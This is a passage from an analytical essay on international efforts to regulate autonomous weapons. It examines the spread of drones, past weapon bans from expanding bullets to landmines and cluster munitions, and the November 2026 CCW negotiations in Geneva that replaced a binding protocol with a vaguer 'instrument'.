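A government that stays outside a treaty may lose standing, and the striking state in the model would join if that loss were worth 9 or more. Wan and colleagues believe that the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions made using them more damaging to a government's reputation, even for states that never signed. But Russia and Ukraine have used them since, so the damage mattered less to them than the military gain they expected.

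Public opinion could make autonomous weapons more or less attractive to a government. Many voters dislike the idea of a machine deciding to kill, and a government that expected outrage after a mistake would benefit less from the weapon. But voters also want fewer of their own soldiers to die. Drones already keep most crews out of danger, so that argument is stronger for autonomous weapons that replace infantry.

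Existing law creates a more serious problem for the model. A government that obeys the law loses nothing when a treaty bans an attack that was already illegal, and the set of elements would ban little else, so g would be close to zero. The limits on area and duration would restrict such a government more, but they contain no figures. Under the model, the United States should therefore be almost indifferent, yet it firmly refuses to make the text binding. It may fear that later interpretations would make the rules stricter, which would raise g. Or the Trump administration may object to any global rules on AI. The first reason fits the model, but the second is unrelated to how often a state is hit.

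A state's allies can give it a reason to oppose a treaty, or they can press for one. Japan and Poland rely on American weapons for their defence, so a ban that weakened the United States could put them in more danger, even if no one ever used an autonomous weapon against them. France and Germany joined the call for a strict negotiating mandate in October 2026, but the United States did not change its position.

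The model also assumes that a ban affects all armed forces equally. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, points out that governments have pursued agreements for advantage as well as for disarmament and stability, and that the United States had several of these aims when it negotiated the 1972 treaty on missile defences. A striking state might therefore sign a treaty that restrained its rivals more than itself. Struck states would gain from it only if it also restrained the country that strikes them.

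### Cheap drones in more hands

The value of p is changing faster than the model's other inputs. ACLED counted 469 non-state armed groups that used drones in attacks at least once in the five years up to 2025, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. In Colombia, ACLED recorded 38 such attacks in 2024 and 149 in 2025. The defence ministry's figures are higher and rise more steeply, from 61 to 333.

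Analysts recorded nearly 60 drone attacks by insurgents in Africa in 2025, almost three times the 2024 total, according to ADF Magazine, which the US military's Africa Command publishes. Al-Shabaab and the Islamic State's Somali branch are working with the Houthis to develop their own drones, so they may become able to strike American forces in Somalia.

Drone techniques spread quickly from one war to another. Ukrainian specialists have trained rebels in northern Mali to use fibre-optic drones against Russian forces (Goxho, 2026), and by November 2026 other African insurgents had taken up Ukrainian methods, according to *African insurgents take to skies with Ukraine-inspired drone tactics* (Daily Sabah, 2026). *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo, 2026) describes how armed groups in Myanmar build and modify drones using commercial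 parts and freely available instructions. *The ungoverned sky* (Paterson and Khalil, 2026) finds that domestic extremists in rich countries have begun to include drones in their attack plots.

A treaty reduces only the danger from those who obey it, so a striking state that faces more danger will not necessarily want one. Suppose its risk rises from 0.05 to 0.3, entirely because of armed groups that will not sign. The treaty still removes only 0.05 of the risk, so its value stays at −9. If the increase had come from states that joined, the treaty would be worth +1.

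Some groups get their drones from governments, as the Houthis do from Iran. If a treaty stopped those supplies and removed half of the new danger from armed groups, its value to the striking state would rise to −4, which is still a loss. The treaty would have little effect on groups that build drones from commercial parts, as in Myanmar.

The spread of drones may also raise g. An army that faces dozens of cheap drones at once will want defences that fire without waiting for an operator, and perhaps autonomous drones to hunt the launch crews. *Lessons from Africa's Drone Wars* (Allen, 2026) recommends layered defences for African governments, which they can start to build without anyone else's agreement.

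### Have striking states changed their positions?

So far there is no clear case of a state that carries out strikes moving towards a treaty because drones had spread. Israel, Russia and the United States were not among the supporters counted in Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* after the committee vote of October 2026. At the Geneva conference that November, all three also opposed the plan for rules by 2028, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

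The United States, Israel and Russia had all become easier to hit. A drone killed three American soldiers in Jordan in January 2024, and the United States voted for that year's resolution but against the next two. A Hezbollah drone killed four soldiers at an Israeli training base in October 2024, and Iran launched hundreds of drones at Israel in June 2025. Israel then moved from abstaining to voting against. Ukrainian drones have hit Russian refineries, airfields and bombers, and Russia has voted against every resolution.

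These cases do not show that being hit hardens a government against a treaty. Donald Trump's return explains the American change better, and Russia opposed a treaty before Ukraine could strike it. At the expert group's session in March 2026, American diplomats repeated what the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* calls a long-standing position and again refused fixed thresholds. But if greater exposure to attack strongly increased support for a treaty, that effect should have appeared first in Russia.

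Other governments, such as India and France, have changed their positions, but these changes are hard to connect with the spread of drones.

The United States has reacted to the spread of drones by selling and buying more of them. In 2020 the first Trump administration loosened its reading of the Missile Technology Control Regime so that American companies could export more large drones, partly because China, which is not a member, was winning customers. In July 2025 Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to buy small drones faster because, he said, America's adversaries were producing millions of cheap ones a year.

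## What earlier treaties show when users and victims of a weapon differ

Governments have tried several times to ban a weapon that some armies used and other people suffered. In 1899 Britain, the main user of expanding bullets, was outvoted when the Hague Peace Conference voted to ban them.

### Expanding bullets, 1899

In the 1890s British soldiers in India complained that their new rifle bullet, which was thin and had a hard metal case, could pass through a charging man without stopping him. In 1896 the Indian army's arsenal at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, responded by making a bullet that spread open on impact, according to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War. It tore a much larger wound and often shattered bone. British troops fired expanding bullets at Pashtun fighters on India's north-western frontier and, in 1898, at the Mahdist army in Sudan.

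Neither the Pashtuns nor the Mahdists had a delegate at the peace conference that opened in The Hague in May 1899, where 20 of the 26 governments were European. Britain's delegate, Sir John Ardagh, argued that ordinary bullets did not protect soldiers against "savage races". Only the United States sided with him, and the ban on expanding bullets passed 22 to 2, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Today in AFJ History* (2013). The British magazine The Spectator protested that the German experiments cited against Britain's bullet had used a different bullet.

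Wounds from colonial wars prompted the ban on expanding bullets. *Humanitarian bullets and man-killers* (Abbenhuis, Bogdan and Wordsworth) describes the ban as largely the product of a media spectacle about those wounds. But the delegates were mostly protecting their own soldiers. Friedrich von Esmarch, the German surgeon who had appealed for the ban, thought the bullets perhaps excusable against "fanatical barbarians" but wanted to keep them out of European wars. Few armies other than Britain's used them, so the other governments gave up little by agreeing to a ban. The declaration bound its parties only in wars with one another, so it would not have protected the Pashtuns even if Britain had signed at once.

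Britain gave up the bullets anyway. It officially went back to the older type for the Boer War and accepted the declaration in 1907. Its military advisers had wanted to sign only if everyone else did, because they feared facing a European enemy that had the more effective bullet. The bullets were also easy to replace. France, Germany and later Britain adopted pointed bullets that could tumble inside the body, which no treaty covered.

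The ban on using expanding bullets in war has held well and now extends to civil wars, though hunters and many police forces still buy them. The United States never joined the ban and considers such bullets unlawful only if an army intends them to cause needless injury. Britain yielded to states that it might one day have to fight, but the United States has no such reason to yield to Somalia.

### Bombing "for police purposes", 1932–34

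In Geneva a generation later, Britain itself proposed a ban on aerial bombing and wrote the colonial exception into the text. The League of Nations had opened its disarmament conference there in February 1932, days after Japanese aircraft bombed the Chapei district of Shanghai. Britain stood to gain from a ban in Europe because bombers from the continent could reach London, but it also wanted to keep using bombing to control Iraq and the Indian frontier.

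The British draft, printed as the League of Nations' *Draft Convention* (1933), tried to serve the interests of both users and victims of bombing. Under Article 34 the parties would give up aerial bombing entirely, "except for police purposes in certain outlying regions". The draft also capped military aircraft at 500 for Japan and 100 for China.

The New Zealand Herald's *Aerial Bombing* (1933) reports that the exception drew strong protest when the conference debated the article in May 1933. Someone asked sarcastically why people in remote regions should enjoy a fruit of civilisation that those nearer the capital had to do without. China's delegate, Wellington Koo, condemned aerial bombing and cited what his country had suffered from foreign raids. The American delegate, Hugh Wilson, wanted a ban that was "absolute, unqualified and universal", because any exception would weaken its moral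 force. The United States had less need of an exception by then, since the marines who had bombed rebels in Nicaragua had left in January.

Anthony Eden, a future prime minister, replied for Britain that bombing unruly tribes spared the troops who would otherwise have to fight them, and that a warning was usually enough. He added that he did not think Iraq would give up bombing. Iraq had become independent the previous October, and its government relied on British aircraft against rebels. If Eden was right, Iraq's government wanted the bombing of its own country to continue, much as Somalia's president welcomes American strikes. The villagers of Waziristan had no delegate of their own, and the British authorities filled India's seat.

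Hansard (1933), the record of British parliamentary debates, shows one member asking the government to reconsider the exception and another, Harold Balfour, asking it not to. Balfour called aircraft the "sole economical means" of meeting Britain's obligations in certain territories, and said that ground warfare would kill more people. Defenders of drones make the same two arguments today. A New Zealand newspaper editorial, *Aerial Armament*, supported Britain on the grounds that the frontier tribes knew "no law but that of force".

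Time magazine reported that a compromise text in 1934 still allowed police bombing in places such as north-west India and Morocco. By then Germany had walked out, and the conference ended with no agreement on bombing or much else. The exception did not cause that failure, which had more to do with German rearmament. Italy went on to bomb Ethiopia, Japan bombed more Chinese cities, and Britain kept bombing Waziristan. Germany bombed Warsaw in September 1939, but Britain and Germany mostly spared each other's cities until 1940 because each feared the other's bombers.

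Article 34 would have banned the kind of bombing Britain feared, but its exception for outlying regions would have let Britain continue its own bombing there. The Geneva expert group's text on autonomous weapons could have a similar effect without such an exception, because it doesn't cover the remotely piloted strikes that states carry out now.

### Landmines, 1997

An antipersonnel mine explodes when anyone steps on it, even long after the war has ended. By the 1990s, mines that governments and rebels had laid in Cambodia, Angola, Afghanistan and Mozambique were maiming farmers and children every week. Many of the mines were made in China, the Soviet Union, Italy or the United States.

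The CCW parties first tried to deal with antipersonnel mines, but in May 1996 they could agree only on tighter limits. That October, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a ban outside the CCW. They did so in Oslo in September 1997 and refused an American request for an exception for Korea. In December, 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa. It bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of the mines. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan stayed out.

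Price (1998), in *Reversing the Gun Sights*, used the campaign against landmines to show that citizens' groups can teach states what their security interests are. Scholars had usually treated states as the only teachers on this subject. In his account, campaigners first made mines an issue by publishing casualty figures and surgeons' testimony that governments had not gathered. They built a network that extended into foreign ministries. They also attached the new demand to older rules, such as the ban on indiscriminate attacks, which Price calls "grafting". Finally, they pressed each government to justify its mines in public, until the burden of proof fell on those who wanted to keep the weapon. This was easier because the governments' answers were weak. A group of retired officers who studied past wars for the Red Cross in 1996 found little evidence that mines had decided battles.

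The treaty greatly reduced production and stocks of antipersonnel mines. More than 50 states once made them. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025), part of the campaign's annual survey, lists twelve that still do or have not ruled it out, of which only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appear to be actively producing or developing them. Parties to the treaty have destroyed more than 55 million mines. Open trade between states nearly ended, although the United States announced two deliveries to Ukraine in late 2024 and Iran has advertised mines for export.

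Use has proved harder to stop. Recorded deaths and injuries from mines and other explosives left by war fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 4,000 by 2013, and then rose again. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports 6,929 for 2025, the highest number since 2020. Half of those casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), and neither country has joined the treaty. Armed groups also lay homemade mines, which caused more casualties in 2024 than any other kind.

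States hit by remote warfare have joined the Mine Ban Treaty more readily than the CCW. Of the nine that are struck but do not strike others, seven belong to the Mine Ban Treaty, including Somalia, Sudan, Yemen and now Lebanon, while only four are parties to the CCW. These governments had two reasons to join the Mine Ban Treaty that do not apply to autonomous weapons. Many of the mines that hurt their people had been laid by forces inside the country, so a government could make its citizens safer by giving up its own mines. The treaty also brings help with clearance. In 2024 donors gave Iraq $60.8 million and Yemen $47.1 million for work on mines, and the United States was among the largest donors although it never joined the treaty.

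### The states that left

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the treaty because the threat from Russia and Belarus had grown. Two weeks later Finland announced that it planned to leave. All five have now left, and the treaty has 162 parties.

Military leaders in Latvia, Estonia and Finland had seen little need for mines before their governments moved to leave the Mine Ban Treaty. Landmine Monitor (2025) quotes the head of Latvia's armed forces, who said in January 2024 that there were "far more efficient and modern weapon systems than landmines". His Estonian counterpart told a parliamentary committee that December that the country could defend itself without leaving the treaty. In 2022 the Finnish military did not consider mines a critical capability. The ministers may have known something the generals had not said in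 public, or they may have wanted to show Russia and their voters that they would rule nothing out. Finland, Lithuania and Poland have indicated that they will make mines again.

Ukraine could not leave the Mine Ban Treaty, because the treaty does not let a state withdraw while it is at war. Instead, it declared a suspension, arguing that Russia's invasion had fundamentally changed the circumstances in which it joined. Landmine Monitor's lawyers reasonably reply that the drafters wrote the treaty for wars and allowed no exceptions. But no court has ordered Ukraine to comply, and its European partners are unlikely to punish a country where Russia has laid at least 13 types of mines.

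Before they left, all five states had voted for the General Assembly's yearly resolution on the treaty and had condemned Russia's mines. As long as they did not expect to fight one of the main users of mines, they accepted a ban that those users had not joined.

### Cluster munitions, 2008

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of small bombs. Some fail to explode and lie on the ground like mines. The United States dropped cluster munitions on Laos during the Vietnam War, and Israel fired them into southern Lebanon in the last days of its 2006 war there.

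Norway opened talks outside the CCW in 2007, and 107 states adopted a ban on cluster munitions in Dublin in May 2008. Laos and Lebanon, which had both been hit by these weapons, joined. Some users also gave them up, including Britain, which had dropped cluster bombs on Kosovo and fired cluster shells in Iraq. The United States, Russia, China and Israel stayed out.

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts munitions that hold fewer than ten small bombs, provided that each bomb weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage a single target, and destroys or disables itself if it fails. The German SMArt 155 artillery shell meets these conditions. It releases two bombs that scan the ground for armoured vehicles and fire at what they find, without a person approving each target. Negotiators counted this ability as a safeguard, since a bomb that fires only at tanks is less likely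 to kill a farmer years later. A treaty on autonomous weapons would have to regulate some of the munitions that the 2008 treaty exempted.

By the end of 2023 the parties to the Convention on Cluster Munitions had destroyed all their declared stocks, about 1.5 million munitions, and none has used cluster munitions since joining. Outside the treaty, Syria's government used them heavily in its civil war, Russia and Ukraine have both used them since 2022, and the United States began sending them to Ukraine in July 2023. In June 2025 Iran fired missiles with cluster warheads at Israel.

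Lithuania became the first state to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions on 6 March 2025, after its parliament voted to withdraw in July 2024. Its government argued that a country facing Russia could not rule out a weapon that Russia uses. Twelve days after the exit, Lithuania and its neighbours recommended leaving the landmine treaty as well. The second decision did not necessarily follow from the first, but Lithuania had by then shown its neighbours that a state could leave a humanitarian treaty with few consequences. Governments still meet on cluster munitions, and did so in Laos in the autumn of 2026, as Fruet (2026) notes in *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament*.

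### Nuclear weapons, 2017

Only Japan has been attacked with nuclear weapons, but the nuclear powers tested their bombs in places such as the Marshall Islands, Kazakhstan, Algeria and French Polynesia. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans using or possessing them, and requires parties to help victims of use and testing. It had 74 parties by October 2025. None has nuclear weapons, and no state that relies on American nuclear protection has joined.

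Several victims have therefore not joined the treaty. Japan is under American protection. The Marshall Islands, where the United States exploded 67 nuclear devices, voted for the treaty but had not joined by then. The United States is responsible for the country's defence and pays for much of its budget. Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union ran its main test site, has joined and is one of the treaty's most active supporters.

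So far, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons shows that a majority of states can outlaw a weapon without changing what its owners do. It came into force in January 2021, and no nuclear-armed state has reduced its arsenal because of it. All nine are modernising their weapons, and China is expanding its arsenal rapidly. Supporters did not expect quick results. Nick Ritchie, a British scholar of nuclear politics, has described the treaty as an attempt by weaker states to delegitimise nuclear weapons, and so the order that lets nine governments keep them. Such pressure could take decades to work, if it works at all.

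### Gas and an enemy who could not answer

Chemical weapons were different, because every great power could both use them and be attacked with them. Germany, France and Britain had all used gas in the First World War. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned using gas but not possessing it, and many governments joined on the condition that they could retaliate if attacked with gas. In the Second World War, Germany, Britain and the United States held large stocks but never used them against each other on the battlefield.

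Italy had been a party to the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical weapons in war, since 1928. It invaded Ethiopia in October 1935, and from that December its aircraft dropped and sprayed mustard gas on Ethiopian soldiers and villagers. Ethiopia had no gas and only a handful of aircraft, so it could not retaliate in kind. The emperor, Haile Selassie, described the spraying to the League of Nations in June 1936 as "a fine, death-dealing rain". The League had imposed sanctions on Italy for the invasion but had left out oil, and it lifted them a few weeks after he spoke.

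Four years later Italy went to war with Britain. It still had gas but did not use it against British troops in North Africa. Italy had the same government and the same treaty obligations in both wars, and the main difference was that Britain could retaliate with gas. Japan, which had signed the protocol but not ratified it, used gas many times against Chinese troops and hardly ever against Americans.

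Fear of retaliation only partly explains why states have refrained from using gas. In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), Price argued that gas had also come to seem uncivilised in a way that other horrors had not. The Pacific war supports his argument, since by 1945 Japan could barely have retaliated and the United States still did not use gas. But the taboo did not protect Ethiopia, which nobody feared, and the other treaty parties would not sacrifice much to enforce it.

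The taboo outlasted that failure. Since 1997 the Chemical Weapons Convention has banned the weapons themselves and provided for inspections, and 193 states have joined it. The United States destroyed the last of its declared stock in 2023. The convention protects weak states as well as strong ones, but the strong states wrote it when they no longer had much use for gas.

### Do treaties restrain the states that stay out?

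In *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017), the political scientist Adam Bower argues that a treaty most states accept creates expectations that even states outside it find damaging to ignore. American conduct offers good examples. The United States has hardly used antipersonnel mines since 1991, and in 2014 it promised to use them only in Korea. Its last known use of cluster munitions was in Yemen in December 2009, when a missile strike on the village of al-Majalah killed about 40 civilians. In 2016 it withheld cluster bombs from Saudi Arabia, which had been dropping them on Yemen, and their American manufacturer, Textron, then stopped making them.

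The diplomatic record also fits Price's argument about the burden of proof. Support for the landmine resolution grew from 142 votes in 1997 to 173 in 2024, and no state voted against it before 2023. India, Pakistan, Cuba and South Korea still abstain, but they say they share the treaty's humanitarian aims and cite special security needs. Russia voted against the resolution in 2024, after abstaining for most of the previous 25 years.

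In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), the American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman argue that a ban on autonomous weapons would be unworkable, because armies will add autonomy step by step and the states most likely to misuse the weapons would ignore the ban. They would prefer the United States and its allies to develop common standards through their own practice.

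Sceptics can draw two further arguments from the history of mines and cluster munitions. The United States stopped exporting mines in 1992, five years before the mine ban treaty, so the treaty may partly have formalised a change that was already under way. The United States also relaxed its restraint when the stakes rose, sending Ukraine cluster shells in 2023 and mines in 2024.

Both sides may be right about different wars. Ukraine is fighting for survival, and a bad reputation matters little by comparison. American strikes in Somalia and Yemen are small operations against enemies who cannot threaten the United States, so the military gain from any one weapon is modest and embarrassment could outweigh it. The United States bombed Yemen often in the years after 2009 with no known cluster strikes, which is consistent with this. A simpler possible explanation is that drone crews were mostly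 aiming at single vehicles and houses and had no use for a weapon that scatters bombs over a field.

If stigma works best in small wars, a treaty that the states carrying out the strikes don't join could be worth more to Somalia than the bargaining model suggests, because in that model a treaty's value depends only on which states join. It would be worth least to Ukraine, which is fighting a large war.

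### From mines to software

Stigmatizing a weapon requires evidence of its use, and mines leave a lot of it. In July 2025 Thailand accused Cambodia of laying new mines along their border, and Cambodia replied that the mines were old. A British mine expert judged from photographs that they had been in the ground for a few months at most. In Yemen, remnants of British-made cluster bombs helped force the British government to admit in December 2016 that Saudi Arabia had used them.

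The wreck of an autonomous drone might reveal its maker, but not necessarily whether a program chose the target. Thailand could use the landmine treaty to demand an explanation from Cambodia through the UN Secretary-General. A similar clause on autonomous weapons would help only if the accused state kept records of its strikes and handed them over.

The weapon's military value may be a bigger obstacle. Campaigners against anti-personnel mines could quote generals who thought them obsolete, yet five European states still left the Mine Ban Treaty because they feared Russia. Few generals call autonomous drones obsolete, so a treaty banning them would probably lose members faster under the threat of war.

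Krause (2014), in *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics*, lists features of successful campaigns, including strategic partnerships, plenty of resources, a chance to reframe the issue and high uncertainty about policy. The campaign against autonomous weapons has Austria and the Red Cross as partners, and it has reframed a technical subject as one about "killer robots". Governments were uncertain about these weapons in 2013, when few had thought about them, but the large armies are much less uncertain now.

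In *How (Not) to Stop the Killer Robots* (2021), Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer argue that campaigners against autonomous weapons have copied the landmine model too closely, because a mine is an object that a treaty can name, whereas autonomy is a function that many weapons can have. They recommend a rule that people must keep control over selecting and engaging targets, with details that vary between weapons. This would suit the air defences that nobody wants to ban. But the rule would be harder to convey on a poster than a child's landmine injury, and campaigners cannot yet show many victims of autonomous weapons.

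The mine ban's effect on trade carries over better to autonomous drones. Mines became hard to buy once most governments had promised not to make or sell them, and manufacturers lost their customers even in countries that never joined. Autonomous drones come from identifiable companies that want to export, and a ban on selling models that hunt people could close off most of their legal market. But a buyer can make a remotely piloted drone autonomous with software from somewhere else. Turning an empty mine casing into a working mine in 1997 also required finding explosives, yet armed groups from Colombia to Myanmar have learned to make their own mines from scratch.

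## How consensus and membership rules shape the outcome

In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a protocol on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding protocol or were open to one, which would be about three-quarters of the members, but the conference ended without a commitment to binding rules. Russia was responsible for most of the visible blocking, but the supporters of a treaty also gave way, and several governments with much experience of remote strikes had no seat.

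### The September report

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch chair of the expert group, presented a first draft to the delegations in 2024, and they worked on it for two and a half years. On 4 September 2026, the last day of the talks, American and Russian opposition had reportedly left agreement in doubt (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). Delegates adopted the report early the next morning.

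Delegations reached agreement mainly by removing provisions. Austria's delegate said that a few delegations had introduced changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) identifies the United States and Russia as the governments that deleted or diluted widely supported provisions. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but Austria's complaint is consistent with his account.

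Delegates then used the gaps in the report to argue over what to do next. At the September meeting that prepared the review conference, the French delegate listed subjects that the group had left out, including legal reviews of weapons that an army has modified. The American delegate named the same subject, according to the United Nations transcript, and concluded that the group "simply needs more time". A government could therefore help remove material from a text and then cite the gaps as a reason to keep talking. Austria argued that another mandate for discussion would not settle what the group had failed to settle in its last week.

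The report also recommended that the review conference decide "by consensus" how the work should continue. That gave every party another veto in November.

### Three plans for the next step

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama published the most ambitious plan in October. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the conference's committee on new weapons, proposed a slower one on 23 October. The American plan became public as the conference opened.

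| Plan | Intended result | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Seven states | Draft protocol | One year, with 25 days of talks in 2027 |
| Schialer (Peru) | Draft protocol | Two years, with 15 days of talks in each |
| United States | Non-binding guidelines | Five years |

Schialer's plan gave the opponents an extra year before bargaining began. It became the main proposal, and a clear majority backed it early in the conference, while about a dozen states supported the one-year deadline.

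Some supporters had also shown early what compromises they might accept. In September Switzerland said it wanted a binding instrument but was open to a mix of legally and politically binding parts. France said it could accept a negotiating mandate but was ready to work on any mandate that could win consensus. Panama took a harder line and proposed that the group meet for at most five days if the parties merely renewed the old mandate.

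Public opinion had little effect on these positions. Løvold reports that 94% of British respondents to a Dynata survey for the Future of Life Institute supported an international treaty to control AI weapons. The British government did not commit to one. The institute campaigns for such a treaty, and respondents could support one without giving anything up.

### The night of 20–21 November

When the conference opened on Monday 16 November, Russia blocked the adoption of the agenda, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Delegates worked around the objection by discussing the mandate informally in private. Løvold has reconstructed how the wording changed.

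| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" to "specify" and "codify" existing law, with further rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | A protocol; then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol"; then one with "binding and non-binding elements" |
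| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

A protocol would have been binding, but an "instrument" need not be. By two in the morning, the supporters had already given up "protocol", the most important word, and with it the promise of binding rules. Russia's final objections, to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", came later and removed the description of what the instrument should contain.

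The word "elaborate" in the expert group's mandate is less of a setback than it looks, because it still allows the group to write a treaty. In 2019 Russia itself sponsored a General Assembly resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the finished treaty in December 2024. The problem is that the rest of the sentence in the mandate doesn't require the group to write one.

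Besides Russia, the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Türkiye and Israel opposed binding rules, according to two EU diplomats who spoke to Politico (Stanciuc 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). Under consensus, one objector can block an agreement, so the others can stay fairly quiet. In a vote, Britain and Japan would have had to oppose the rules publicly.

### Why the majority gave way

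Every party has the same veto, but it is more useful to a government that is content with the status quo. If the conference had collapsed, the United States and Russia would have kept the existing law, which they say is sufficient. Supporters of a treaty would have lost the expert group, whose mandate was ending, and they had no other negotiations under way.

According to a Brazilian diplomat whose account Stanciuc relays, Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reports that Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, had argued on Friday that failure would be terrible for the United Nations and for human beings. He may well have been right, but saying so during the negotiation showed Russia how much the other side would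 concede to get an agreement.

The Russian head of delegation reportedly insisted that Moscow had not authorized him to accept negotiations of any kind, which nobody in the room could verify. Robert Putnam, an American political scientist, described in 1988 how limits at home can strengthen a negotiator abroad, since the other side has to adjust to them or go without a deal.

Supporters of strict rules have used the veto successfully before. In 2011 the United States and other large owners of cluster munitions proposed a CCW protocol that would have banned only those made before 1980. About 50 states refused it because it was weaker than the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which many of them had already joined and which would remain in force without the protocol. In 2026 the supporters of rules on autonomous weapons had no comparable treaty to fall back on.

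The 2011 refusal also meant that the CCW dropped the subject and the large owners avoided even the weak limits they had offered to accept.

### What the parties agreed

The expert group will meet again from 2027 and report in 2028. It will work on an instrument under humanitarian law, though the parties left the instrument's legal status open. They could still make it a binding protocol, but that would also require consensus.

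Julien Thöni, the Swiss president of the conference, called the deal a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. He told reporters that it showed diplomacy could "still deliver concrete results" in a divided world, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also called it a significant achievement, but acknowledged that the glass could be seen as half full or half empty. António Guterres had wanted treaty negotiations to start by the end of 2026, when he leaves office. The Red Cross, which had asked for binding rules within a year, regretted the outcome.

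The favourable reading has some merit. The experts' 2023 mandate was to produce elements of an instrument, and their new one is to produce the instrument itself. The group also starts with a description of autonomous weapons that the United States, Russia, China and India did not block. A diplomat from a country that wants new law told Reuters that the result was disappointing but "could have been much worse".

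The critics have the stronger argument on timing. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, told the Associated Press that the parties were "pushing the can down the road for two more years", as ABC News reports. If armies adopt autonomous drones as quickly as the war in Ukraine suggests, the group will be writing in 2028 about weapons that many soldiers already use. The next American president takes office in January 2029, so the parties will probably consider the report while the Trump administration can still object.

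### Which struck states have a seat

States that carry out strikes are much more likely to belong to the CCW than states that are only struck. The table gives the year each party joined.

| Status in the CCW | Struck only | Both struck and striking |
|---|---|---|
| Party | Iraq (2014), Lebanon (2017), Mali (2001), Niger (1992) | Israel (1995), Pakistan (1985), Russia (1982), Ukraine (1982) |
| Signed in 1981, never ratified | Sudan | None |
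| Outside | Libya, Somalia, Syria, Yemen | Iran |

Four of the nine states that are struck but do not strike others are parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Seven of the eight states that strike others are parties, including Türkiye, Britain and the United States, and the exception is Iran. Palestine has been a party since 2015.

Sudan can attend and speak, as can governments that never signed, but none of them can block a decision. Egypt, which signed in 1981 but has not ratified, is in the same position. In October 2026 it called for negotiations with a fixed deadline at the United Nations in New York, but it had no veto in Geneva when the parties dropped the word "negotiate".

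Somalia and Yemen could have joined the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and argued for a protocol, but this would not have changed the result. The convention works by consensus, so adding supporters to the 98 states that already agree does not overcome an objection. Joining also takes some work, because a new party must accept at least two of the convention's protocols and pay a yearly share of the costs.

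A seat at the talks lets a state that has been attacked describe what happened to it. At the United Nations preparatory meeting in September, Palestine's delegate said that armies and companies test new weapons mainly on people of the Global South, including Palestinians, and then market them as "battle-tested". The speech also covered unexploded munitions and white phosphorus in Gaza, subjects that already have protocols. No other delegation in that debate linked the treaty so directly to the experience of its own population.

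### Russia and the observers

The European Union has attended CCW meetings as an observer since 1995. Since 2022 it has often used its speaking time to condemn Russia's war against Ukraine, and Russia has objected.

In November 2023, the dispute over observers forced the CCW's parties to hold their whole annual meeting informally and negotiate its outcome behind closed doors, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes*. They did much the same a year later, after Russia again refused to consent to the rules of procedure unless observers were restricted (Varella 2024, *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 4*).

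By then few governments wanted to run these meetings. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* (2025) records that the Eastern European group gave up its turn to choose the president of the 2026 review conference. The Non-Aligned Movement, next in line, could not present a candidate either. The Western group nominated Thöni in June 2026, five months before the conference.

Russia made its demands more specific in the week before the conference. It wanted observers to speak only in one slot at the end of the day, and "in a non-politicised manner". If any party complained that an observer had broken that condition, the chair would have to stop the whole slot. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, reports that Ireland called this "a prospective veto" over what observers say. The United States also objected. Two annual meetings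 on mines and unexploded munitions, on 12 and 13 November, ended without even an agenda.

Russia has a reasonable point about the EU. All 27 EU members are parties and can condemn the invasion in their own names, so the EU's speech adds another European voice to a forum of states. But Russia's remedy would also cover other observers, including the Red Cross and the campaigners who record civilian deaths. If Russia applied the same condition to observer states, whose statements it has also criticised, a Yemeni delegate who complained about American strikes would risk ending the session.

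Closed meetings also put governments that cannot attend at a disadvantage. The UN broadcasts formal meetings live and publishes automatic transcripts of them, so an official in Mogadishu could have followed the September debate remotely, but not the closed November bargaining over the words "negotiate" and "elaborate".

### Money and staff

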